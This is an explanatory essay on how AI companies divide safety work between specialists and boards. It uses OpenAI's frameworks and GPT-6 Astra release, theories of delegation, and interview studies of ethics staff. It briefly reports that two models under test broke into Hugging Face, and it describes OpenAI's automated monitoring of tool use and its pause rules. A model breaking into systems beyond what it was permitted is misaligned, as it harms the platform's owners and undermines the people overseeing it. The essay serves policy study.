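# Why AI companies treat safety as a technical issue, and what board engagement changes

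## How safety work and board oversight are organised in AI companies

Safety work in an artificial intelligence (AI) company means testing the company's models for dangerous behaviour and building safeguards against it. A specialist group, the safety team, does most of this work. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, decides when a model goes on sale, how much money and computing power each team gets, and what people earn. In this arrangement, called delegation, specialists handle a subject while other people control its budget, timing and pay. Companies delegate tax, patents and payroll in the same way, usually without problems.

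AI safety is a harder case because the possible harm is so large. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks including a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A common proposal is to show the board of directors risk metrics alongside revenue forecasts, so that safety influences the company's strategy. Risk metrics are regularly reported numbers that show how large a risk is or how well a safeguard works.

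### Boards, committees and frameworks

The board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive and is legally responsible for overseeing the company. Directors meet only at intervals, many have other jobs, and most of what they read about the company comes from the managers they oversee. Committees of directors do much of the board's detailed work. Each committee covers one subject, such as audit, risk or safety, and reports to the full board. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks.

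OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, an unusual legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how to weigh these interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee. According to the Foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices throughout OpenAI. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and that the committee can halt a release. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors.

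A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when they reach set danger levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, but METR includes intentions and both internal and external oversight in that category, so the count does not show how many boards receive regular reports.

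### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published parts of its reasoning before the launch. The rules come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*.

Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The framework has two such levels. High means that a model significantly expands an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that can accept the result or ask for deeper study by human attackers, outside evaluators or a laboratory. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber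 capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that internal tests and expert assessments of Astra could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold solely because it could not rule out that they were.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that two other models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended automated monitoring to all of Astra's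 work with software tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Specialists can stop a training job. The post about the two-week pause does not mention the board, so it is unclear whether the directors approved the pause or learned of it afterwards.

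The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether a launch goes ahead and whether to accept the remaining risk. Before that decision, staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair. Under Appendix B of the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it.

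OpenAI released Astra to selected customers with strengthened protections, as its first model at the Critical level, according to the company's *Safety overview*. It had planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report accompanying the release, lists alignment tests by two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research.

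Under Appendix B, the Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are considerable, but the appendix does not say when the committee must be told of a test result, or make its approval a condition of release. The only thing the *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to present to the committee is material changes to the framework itself. Directors must therefore be told when the rules are materially changed, but they learn of a worrying test score only if management passes it on or they ask, as they sometimes do. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models.

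OpenAI has since tightened the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review between each of three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. The committee's role remains as loosely defined as before, since the company's judgements at each stage "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

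Safety findings can stop a product. OpenAI held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Jain, a safety specialist, explained the decision, but under the framework the chief executive or a delegate makes it.

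### The three lines

Banks and other large companies often divide risk control into three lines. The first consists of the people whose work creates the risk, such as traders at a bank, or the researchers who train a model and the product staff who sell it at an AI company. The second consists of risk and compliance officers, who check the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else follows the procedures. Internal auditors usually report to a committee of the board, which makes it harder for an executive to suppress their findings.

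OpenAI's arrangements only partly fit this scheme. The Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, although it advises the executives who appoint it. A third line is harder to find. Appendix B lists no internal auditor, and the legal and compliance reviews in the *Frontier Governance Framework* are also second-line work. Outside evaluators are independent, but they test models rather than check whether management followed its own procedure.

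Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend a related structure for AI developers, with a named owner for each risk, board oversight of management's risk decisions, and an audit function shielded from peer pressure. They also make the idea of a risk metric more precise. A company first sets a risk tolerance, for instance no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks a risk indicator, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, and a control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, and sets a threshold for each. Once the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. A board that sees only the hacking score, without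 the risk tolerance, cannot judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Technical issue or strategic priority

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters when Astra came out that safety "has to become our top priority". An executive can say this sincerely without changing any of the company's routines. Five facts, all observable in principle, are better evidence of a company's priorities.

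| | Safety as a technical issue | Safety as a strategic priority |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the subject | A team leader some levels below the chief executive | A named executive who answers for it to the board |
| Who can delay a launch | Specialists advise, and an executive with growth targets decides | Someone with no stake in the launch date can hold it back |
| Budget | A share of the research or product budget, which managers can cut in a busy quarter | A separate budget that the board approves |
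| Executives' pay | Depends on revenue and growth | Depends partly on safety results |
| Board agenda | Comes up after an incident, or in an appendix | A standing agenda item, discussed at every regular meeting whether or not anything has gone wrong |

OpenAI's published rules give a mixed result. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that its research leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to Jain. OpenAI was responding to a press report that it had broken up the team responsible, which it denies. The chief executive decides on launches, and the board can overrule those decisions. OpenAI does commit substantial resources to monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. But the framework makes leadership responsible for resourcing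 safeguards, and management can usually withdraw resources it has granted. Appendix B contains no rule on executives' pay and no schedule of reports to the board.

These five tests show where safety stands in the organisation, but not how safe the product is. A company could pass all five and still sell a dangerous model, while a small developer whose chief executive reads every model test result might fail most of them and be fairly safe.

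### The proposal and its three links

Suppose an invented AI company has a nine-member board that meets for four hours each quarter. At one meeting, the finance chief spends fifty minutes on revenue and shows that moving the next launch from March to May would cost $300 million in sales this year. The directors later approve the March date. A table from the safety team, on page 140 of the board papers, shows that in tests the safeguards stopped 91% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, below the team's own target of 98%. Nobody has hidden these results, but they are not presented at the meeting and no director asks about them.

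Under the proposal, the 91 and the 98 would appear beside the $300 million, and the head of the safety team would be there to explain them. This would make people safer only if three conditions hold.

- **Information.** The directors learn of the risk in a form they can use. This link breaks if management picks a flattering metric, or if no director can tell whether 91% is alarming.
- **Decisions.** The board does something it would otherwise not have done: it moves the launch, pays for better safeguards or narrows the release. The link breaks if the directors note the figure and approve March anyway.
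- **Outcomes.** Harm falls. It may not, if safeguards that stop 98% of test attacks do worse against real attackers, or if the attackers simply turn to a competitor's model.

A chain like this is weaker than it looks. If each link had a 70% chance of holding once the one before it had held, all three would hold only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). These figures are made up, but they illustrate why it matters which link a piece of evidence tests. OpenAI's framework, for example, is relevant to the first link and slightly to the second, because it sets out what directors may see and what they may overrule. It cannot show what directors would have done without those powers, or whether people were harmed less as a result.

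There is no known controlled experiment on the boards of AI companies, such as one that gives safety reports to randomly chosen boards and compares them with the rest. This would be hard to do because METR's list has only twelve companies, board papers are confidential, and the worst harms are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Evidence on the later links therefore has to come largely from other industries, such as hospitals, banks, food and aircraft manufacture. These industries have far more boards to compare and longer records of harm, and some have had new rules that applied to only some companies. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, whereas hospitals can count their deaths every year.

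## Theories of why companies leave safety to specialists

Economists, management scholars and sociologists have different explanations for why a company would delegate a subject like safety. Most of this work is decades old and is not about AI. It is useful here because the explanations differ on where the process that leads from information to decisions to outcomes is weakest, and so lead to different predictions about what happens when a board takes up safety.

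### Safety is harder to measure than revenue

An employer who cannot observe effort has to pay for results, which depend partly on luck. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how closely pay should follow results when some results are much easier to measure than others.

The simplest case has one task. The company sees the employee's effort plus a random error, and it pays a fixed salary plus a share b of the measured result. A larger b encourages effort, but it also exposes the employee to luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. If one unit of effort is worth 1 to the company, the share that leaves the two sides best off together is

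b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here r is the employee's aversion to risk, c is how steeply the personal cost of effort rises with effort, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error, or noise. The employee works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which gives an effort of b/c. The joint gain is the value of the work (b/c) minus the costs of the effort (b²/2c) and the risk (r·b²·σ²/2), and it is largest at the b above.

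Revenue is easy to count, so its noise might be 0.25. If r and c are both 1, b is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. Safety is harder to measure, because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence that staff were careful rather than lucky. If its noise is 4, b is 1/5 = 0.2. In this model, the company should tie pay four times as closely to revenue as to safety, even though it values an hour of work on either equally.

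The calculation so far assumes that the two tasks don't compete for time. If one manager has to divide a working week between them, the manager will spend all of it on revenue, because an hour on revenue earns four times as much as an hour on safety. To get any safety work done, the company has to reward both tasks equally, and with the same figures the general version of the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 4), or about 0.19, for each. Noise in the safety measure therefore lowers the reward for revenue from 0.8 to 0.19. If nobody can measure safety at all, its reward is zero, so the reward for revenue must also be zero and a flat salary is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare this with paying teachers by test scores, which critics expect to crowd out the teaching of curiosity and writing.

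A company that wants strong incentives for growth can split the job. In the model, one employee should take the tasks that are easy to measure and another should take the rest, with the first employee's pay tied more closely to results. A salaried safety team working alongside product staff with revenue targets roughly fits this recommendation. The model also assigns each task to one employee, which is an argument against making safety everyone's responsibility.

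Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks cannot be split, since a factory worker can always trade care for speed. Setting a launch date cannot be split either, because a chief executive who moves it from March to May is making a decision about both revenue and safety. Their model suggests giving the chief executive weaker rewards for growth, or setting a fixed rule such as no release without adequate safeguards, because rules can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure.

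A board's safety metric therefore helps only as far as it is accurate. Cutting the noise from 4 to 1 raises the one-task weight from 0.2 to 0.5. Showing directors the same noisy number more often leaves the weight at 0.2, and a misleading metric could make things worse. The model concerns the decisions link, where everyone may know about the risk and still spend the week on revenue. It has some support from studies of electronics companies, though their setting is very different from directors overseeing catastrophic risks. Those companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

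### What reaches the boardroom

In the invented company whose safety results were on page 140 of the board papers, no director raised the table, so pay may have had nothing to do with why safety was left to specialists. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, explains what companies do by what their decision-makers attend to. People act on the few issues and answers they have in mind, where issues are problems, opportunities and threats, and answers are the actions available. What they have in mind depends more on their situation than on their character, and the company's rules, resources and relationships create that situation.

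Issues get attention through meetings, reports and budget requests, and small changes in the details of these can significantly alter what a company does. For a committee meeting, Ocasio lists the place, the length, the agenda, the papers on the table and the voting rules. A meeting held in a factory, for instance, brings production problems to mind. This theory supports the proposal more strongly than any other here, because moving the 91% figure from page 140 to the slide with the $300 million would take almost no effort and might change the vote.

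The effect of a safety figure depends on which meeting receives it. A company may consider long-term threats in its strategic plan but short-term cash when it approves investments, so even a busy safety committee may have no effect on the budget meeting. *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation* (Ocasio and Joseph, 2005) describes strategy as developing through operational and governance channels, some tightly connected and some loosely. A board discussion with no connection to the release process would be a very loosely connected channel.

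Directors can also do more with the 91% if somebody has prepared an answer for them to vote on, such as a later or narrower release. Even then, the chief executive can influence a board committee without attending its meetings, as Ocasio illustrates with the committee that sets executives' pay. And a plan that the leadership adopts still needs many more decisions before it changes anybody's work.

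Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and collaborators as evidence that situations direct attention. People littered less in clean places, and even less when a single piece of rubbish lay in an otherwise clean place, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. These experiments are modest support for a claim about directors with $300 million at stake. The theory is also hard to refute. Ocasio considers it an advantage that the theory can explain both companies that adapt and companies that do not, but if a board discusses safety every quarter and changes nothing, a defender can always reply that the directors' real attention was elsewhere.

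### Committees adopted for outsiders

A company may also set up a safety committee without much intention of using it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organisation looks like. Organisations adopt the expected features because these bring legitimacy, money and protection from blame, whether or not they work. For example, an organisation needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, regardless of whether anyone enforces them. Economic forecasts can serve the same purpose even if nobody reads or believes them, because they reassure investors beforehand and help managers show they were prudent if the plan fails.

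The structure an organisation is expected to have often fits its daily work badly. Enforcing it strictly disrupts the work, but dropping it loses legitimacy, so organisations keep the structure and let the work diverge from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals without checking closely, goals stay vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and organisations avoid data on results, as hospitals do with cure rates. Handing safety to a specialist team can thus be a way of decoupling it. Boards take part too, since boards of trustees tend to accept credentials and evaluations at face value.

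If the decoupling theory is right, a board committee may meet and keep minutes without changing anything, and companies in the same industry will have similar formal structures but behave differently. The theory fits best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan place schools and research units in that group and carmakers nearer the other end, because a customer can inspect a car. AI safety is closer to the schools' end, because users can tell whether a model writes good code but can hardly tell whether it would help someone plan an attack. METR found that twelve developers have policies with common elements. Decoupling would produce that similarity, but so would twelve companies copying a good idea.

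In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI. They warn that people come to do risk management for its own sake, and they describe some auditing and documentation of models as ritual that nobody has validated.

Decoupling isn't necessarily cynical, since staff who believe in the formal structure often make things work informally behind it. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall, and they offer hypotheses for others to test rather than measurements of their own. But their theory implies that a company's reporting lines, board agenda and approved budgets may not reflect its priorities, because these are all formal structure and a company can decouple any of them from its actual work.

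### Warnings that fade on the way up

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets. In *Changing NASA*, the sociologist Vaughan (2006) traces the accident to years of decisions that made sense to the people who made them, rather than to carelessness or ignorance.

The shuttle's design allowed no erosion of the O-rings. Engineers found some after the second flight, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted it, which set a precedent. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, so the engineers believed they had solved the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that they used a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and the shuttle kept coming back. When erosion became frequent, they took its regularity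 as a sign that the machine was working as expected. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts what its own standards once ruled out.

Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's layout conceals the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA's top administrators relied on the project engineers for both data and analysis, so they received the conclusion that the erosion was acceptable. Each launch had passed a four-level review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking and could not run independent tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals.

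The evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference about the unusual cold, but nobody had told the safety staff about the call. Engineers recommended waiting. Managers asked them to prove flying was unsafe, although the normal rule was to prove it was safe.

This is discouraging for the information link, because NASA already had a safety review before every flight. A board that asks for a risk metric may get a number that already looks normal after a series of small, reasonable compromises. If the invented company launches with its safeguards at 91% and nothing bad happens, the team may well lower its target from 98% to 90%, and the directors will then see a company that beats its target.

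The commission that investigated Challenger recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, so the office also looks like a case of decoupling. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to foam debris, a hazard it had come to accept much as it had accepted the one that destroyed Challenger.

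Both cases are disasters, so they can show how people come to disregard a warning but not how often this happens, since programmes with the same habits and better luck are left out. The Columbia inquiry's similar verdict is not independent support, because Vaughan worked on its staff and wrote most of the chapter on the accident's history.

### Competition between companies

Some pressure comes from outside the organisation. The Challenger commission told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, but Congress and the White House decided what those resources were. AI companies face pressure from rivals, whose actions no single board controls.

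Suppose the invented company has one competitor, and both plan to launch in March. Each board believes that two more months of safety work would save its own company $150 million in accident costs. If both wait until May, each loses $50 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $300 million, and the other gains $250 million.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches in March |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | +$100 million | −$150 million |
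| **Company launches in March** | +$250 million | 0 |

Each figure is the company's result compared with both companies launching in March. Each company does better by launching, whatever its rival does, so both launch, although both would be better off waiting. This happens even though these directors have perfect information and give safety their full attention. An agreement or a law that binds both companies would change the outcome.

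The result would change if each board expected the extra work to save its own company more than $300 million, because it would then wait whatever its rival did. Competition therefore does the most damage where the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, whose losses do not appear in the company's accounts. Even under competition, a company can choose to pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training in the summer of 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

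### The case for leaving safety to experts

Much delegation is sensible because part-time directors cannot answer technical questions, such as whether a safeguard stops 91% or 98% of attacks, or whether the test attacks resemble real ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom give an economic reason for separating jobs, and Ocasio notes that people who concentrate on a few issues handle them faster and more accurately.

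Research on dangerous technologies suggests the same conclusion. The political scientist La Porte describes highly reliable organisations in *NASA Cultures*, the part of a NASA volume that also contains Vaughan's chapter, drawing on studies of operations such as nuclear power plants. He writes that these organisations have strong technical competence, decentralise decisions and reward staff who report errors. He adds that they pursue production as hard as safety and need outsiders to watch them.

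The Challenger teleconference also supports deferring to experts. The engineers wanted to delay the launch, and the shuttle would probably have stayed on the ground if they had had more power that evening. But engineers had helped make the O-ring erosion seem normal over the preceding years, so expertise alone was not enough.

Kroll and colleagues object that safety is a property of a whole system, including its incentives and procedures, and that accidents happen even when every component works as specified. They cite a model that helped decide which patients needed extra care and used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. The example shows that specialists can miss something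 important, though a director reading a quarterly summary probably would not have caught it either.

The efficiency argument is strongest for measuring how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. It is much weaker for deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for $300 million in sales. Somebody in the company has to make that decision, and skill at testing models gives nobody special authority to make it.

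### Where the theories disagree

Suppose a board starts to discuss a safety metric at every regular meeting. The explanations lead to quite different expectations.

| Explanation | Link most at risk | Likely effect of the new agenda item | What would help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Decisions | Small, unless the metric is accurate | Weaker rewards for growth, or a fixed release rule |
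| Limited attention | Information and decisions | Launches and budgets change, if the same meeting settles them | Prepared options for directors to vote on |
| Decoupling | Decisions | More paperwork and the same work | Inspection of the work itself |
| Structural secrecy | Information | Directors see a reassuring number | Safety staff with their own money and a direct line to the board |
| Competition | Decisions | Small, where delay is expensive | Rules that bind every rival |
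| Efficient delegation | Usually none | Little benefit, and some risk that amateurs overrule experts | More authority for specialists |

The attention and decoupling theories conflict most directly over boards that did not choose the change. If a law requires reluctant companies to set up safety committees, the attention theory implies that their spending and launch decisions will shift, while the decoupling theory implies that they will keep minutes of committee meetings but otherwise change little. Companies that set up committees voluntarily are a poor test because they may already have cared more about safety.

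The theories also differ on whether pay and penalties can improve safety. In the multitask model, a smaller bonus for growth shifts hours towards safety. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan uses the Challenger case to argue for scepticism about deterrence as a way to control organisations. A penalty can deter only people who see the danger, and NASA's managers believed they were flying within safe limits.

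The attention and structural secrecy theories also imply different remedies. If attention is the problem, giving safety figures a prominent place on the agenda should help, even when management supplies them. Prominence isn't enough if the problem is structural secrecy, because the figures then need to come from an independent source. Accident inquiries can help distinguish the two explanations by establishing whether directors overlooked an accurate warning or never received one.

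## Interviews with people who do safety and ethics work in technology companies

Researchers have interviewed dozens of people whose job is to check AI products for harm. These employees see how launch decisions are made, but they work a few levels below the board and know less about what reaches directors. Their accounts are therefore mainly useful for testing the decisions link, and they contain very little evidence about whether harm fell. Most of the interviewees work in what the industry calls responsible AI, where the usual problems are unfair, opaque or intrusive systems rather than catastrophes.

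### Who the researchers spoke to

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at large technology companies, and on about 40 hours of observation at talks and conferences. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 ethics professionals in the United States, from eight companies. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson asked 16 people from 13 companies in summer 2023 what had persuaded their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Those companies ranged from firms with a few dozen staff to banks and manufacturers with more than 50,000.

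All three teams recruited partly through social media and referrals from earlier interviewees, so the samples are self-selected. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The findings could be too negative, because people with a grievance may be keener to talk, or too positive, because those with the worst stories may work for companies with the strictest lawyers. None of the three studies describes an interviewee who sat on a company's board, and engineers and product managers seldom attend board meetings.

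Safety and ethics staff have made such complaints for about as long as the field has existed. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd traced the difficulty of the work to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that technology can fix social problems, that the ablest people should decide, and that markets should settle the rest. Deng, Balayn and colleagues report in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) that *Owning Ethics* also recorded companies telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Rakova and colleagues (2021) blamed weak decision-making structures in which nobody was accountable, and companies that chose projects haphazardly after something had gone wrong.

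### How the review comes last

Interviewees rarely met open hostility, and most described product teams as agreeable. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that the public had become much more aware of AI's harms over five years. Problems start when a company sets the launch date. Leaders choose dates that will beat investors' expectations, and product managers control the time, money and staff. An ethics worker who wants a dataset relabelled may have to persuade a product manager to pay for it out of the project's budget. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team gets in the way of a launch.

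Once the release date is fixed, the review has to fit into the remaining time. Product teams often called in reviewers after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product goals typically cover two weeks to three months, so teams keep choosing quick patches over slower remedies such as collecting better data. One company introduced a blocklist before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. An applied scientist who had to reduce the harms of a major new product recalled being told that the team had three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures.

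Reviewers who are brought in late also get less information. Some product teams gave them no way to test a product as customers would use it, so the reviewers wrote their own scripts to collect its output. Other teams withheld release dates. This also weakens the information link, because any figure that later reaches management or the board depends on tests like these.

By this stage the reviewer has to prove that the product is harmful, which is also how the managers in the Challenger teleconference placed the burden of proof. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who received a fairness test asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. Revenue goals are clearer. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees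 contrasted the case for ethics work with a promise to raise a product's main target metric by 20% by the end of the quarter. Prevented harms can't be counted in that way. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes this imbalance between work that can be measured and work that can't.

Employees who object take a personal risk. Companies tend to promote people who meet launch dates and product targets, and one interviewee told Ali and colleagues that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one to find a serious fault just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure.

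California and the European Union have since applied whistleblower protections to the largest AI developers, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Speaking up can also work. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such protections, examined six named whistleblowers and found that all of them tried internal channels before going outside. It also found that their companies changed something in every case. But these six became known because they went outside, so their cases don't show how often companies ignore warnings raised only internally.

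Frequent reorganisations make all of this harder. Reviewers without formal authority depend on personal relationships, and a reorganisation can break up relationships that took years to build. The intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

Under these conditions, reviewers start to ask for less. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company can release. Teams focus on problems that the law covers, that customers notice or that have already caused a scandal. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get other work done if it hurt the product and carried no legal risk in the near future. Several interviewees also accepted that their job was to inform rather than decide. They had much more control over measuring a problem than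 over fixing it, and many knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

This can happen at the invented company with the March launch even if nobody is careless. The directors choose the date in the autumn, but the team runs its tests in February. By the time it gets the 91% result, a delay would cost $300 million, and the head of the safety team has to show that closing the gap of seven percentage points is worth more than that.

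Ali and colleagues interpret their findings as decoupling, the gap between formal structure and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described. They distinguish policies that staff ignore from policies that staff follow faithfully without changing the outcome. The second problem is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure, and they expect it in AI ethics. A board committee that meets every quarter could have the same problem. Both they and Ahlawat's team had the theory in mind when they analysed the interviews, so the good fit supports it less than if they had started without it.

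One interviewee, a senior manager at a large company, defended the existing arrangement. He told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the company's fairness team, because a small group could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. This is the efficiency argument for delegation, and he is right about the team's limited capacity. But he also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

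### Arguments and sponsors that won priority

Wang and colleagues asked what had worked, which makes their study the most useful one for judging whether attention from the top would help. Their interviewees mentioned these arguments most often, or found them useful:

| Argument | Interviewees who raised it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad press | All 16 | One company kept its work invisible for fear of criticism |
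| Legal compliance | Nearly all | Rules can forbid collecting the data needed to measure bias |
| Customers' demands | 13 | Stronger in healthcare and finance than elsewhere |
| Standing out from competitors | 7 | Nobody agrees how much is enough, so a token effort may do |
| Precedents from environmental work, such as carbon reporting | 4 | Helps only where such work is already established |

These counts show how often interviewees raised an argument, not how well it worked. But six interviewees kept or recommended a list of other companies' public failures, and one called pointing to such failures the most effective thing. Good press had little effect. Ten said that responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness and financial success, so they usually presented it as a way to achieve both.

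Lawyers were powerful allies. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement among executives. But the fear of lawsuits can also discourage safety work. An interviewee told Wang and colleagues that companies worry about what a court case might force them to disclose. Another drawback was uncertainty about whether the work itself created legal risk. A company worried about disclosure might prefer to keep an alarming risk metric out of its board papers.

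Some of the sponsors were executives. One chief executive became interested after attending an academic conference on fairness in computing. Another interviewee explained that if a chief executive writes to staff about rigour and quality, the ethics team can present its work as serving those goals. One leader's wish was enough if that leader had great power, if the company was very hierarchical, or if it was small and its leaders agreed. Elsewhere, executives had some influence but could not decide alone. They could also obstruct the work, for instance because they did not want to set a standard that others would later hold them to.

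Executive support for ethics teams is fragile. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that sympathetic executives gave these teams staff and money and sided with them in disputes with product leaders. But several interviewees were laid off before or after the interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee while a volunteer informally took on some of the work.

Boards of directors do not appear in Wang and colleagues' results, either as sponsors or as obstacles. This is only weak evidence that boards do nothing, since an engineer who sees an executive change course may not know that a director asked for it. But the best study of successful persuasion therefore offers no example of the proposal in practice. The closest example is advice an ethics worker passed on to Ali and colleagues, that if the chief executive ever made ethics or fairness one of the company's "North Star" metrics,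 the few numbers that guide everybody's work, it "would have just changed everything". This was a hope, and it concerned the chief executive rather than the board.

Some findings support giving senior people better information. At the companies with the most developed procedures, Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams had to submit test results and risk assessments before release. Senior leaders appeared to read them closely and asked whether teams had picked flattering data. Reviewers could then require essential changes before launch, although they left slower ones for later releases. The information and decisions links both seem to hold here, at least up to senior management. The procedures had often begun as voluntary and become compulsory once leaders backed them.

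The interviews also suggest how to present a metric. Seven of the people Wang and colleagues spoke to wanted better measurements, and three had the most success when they combined a number with a story about what happened to a real user. Directors might therefore learn more from the 91% if they also saw one of the attacks that got through. Another interviewee's company used "time-boxes", in which a product team agreed to delay release by a fixed number of weeks to work on the problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. However, a team can meet the terms of a time-box by spending four weeks on a safeguard that still fails.

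### Whether the pattern still holds

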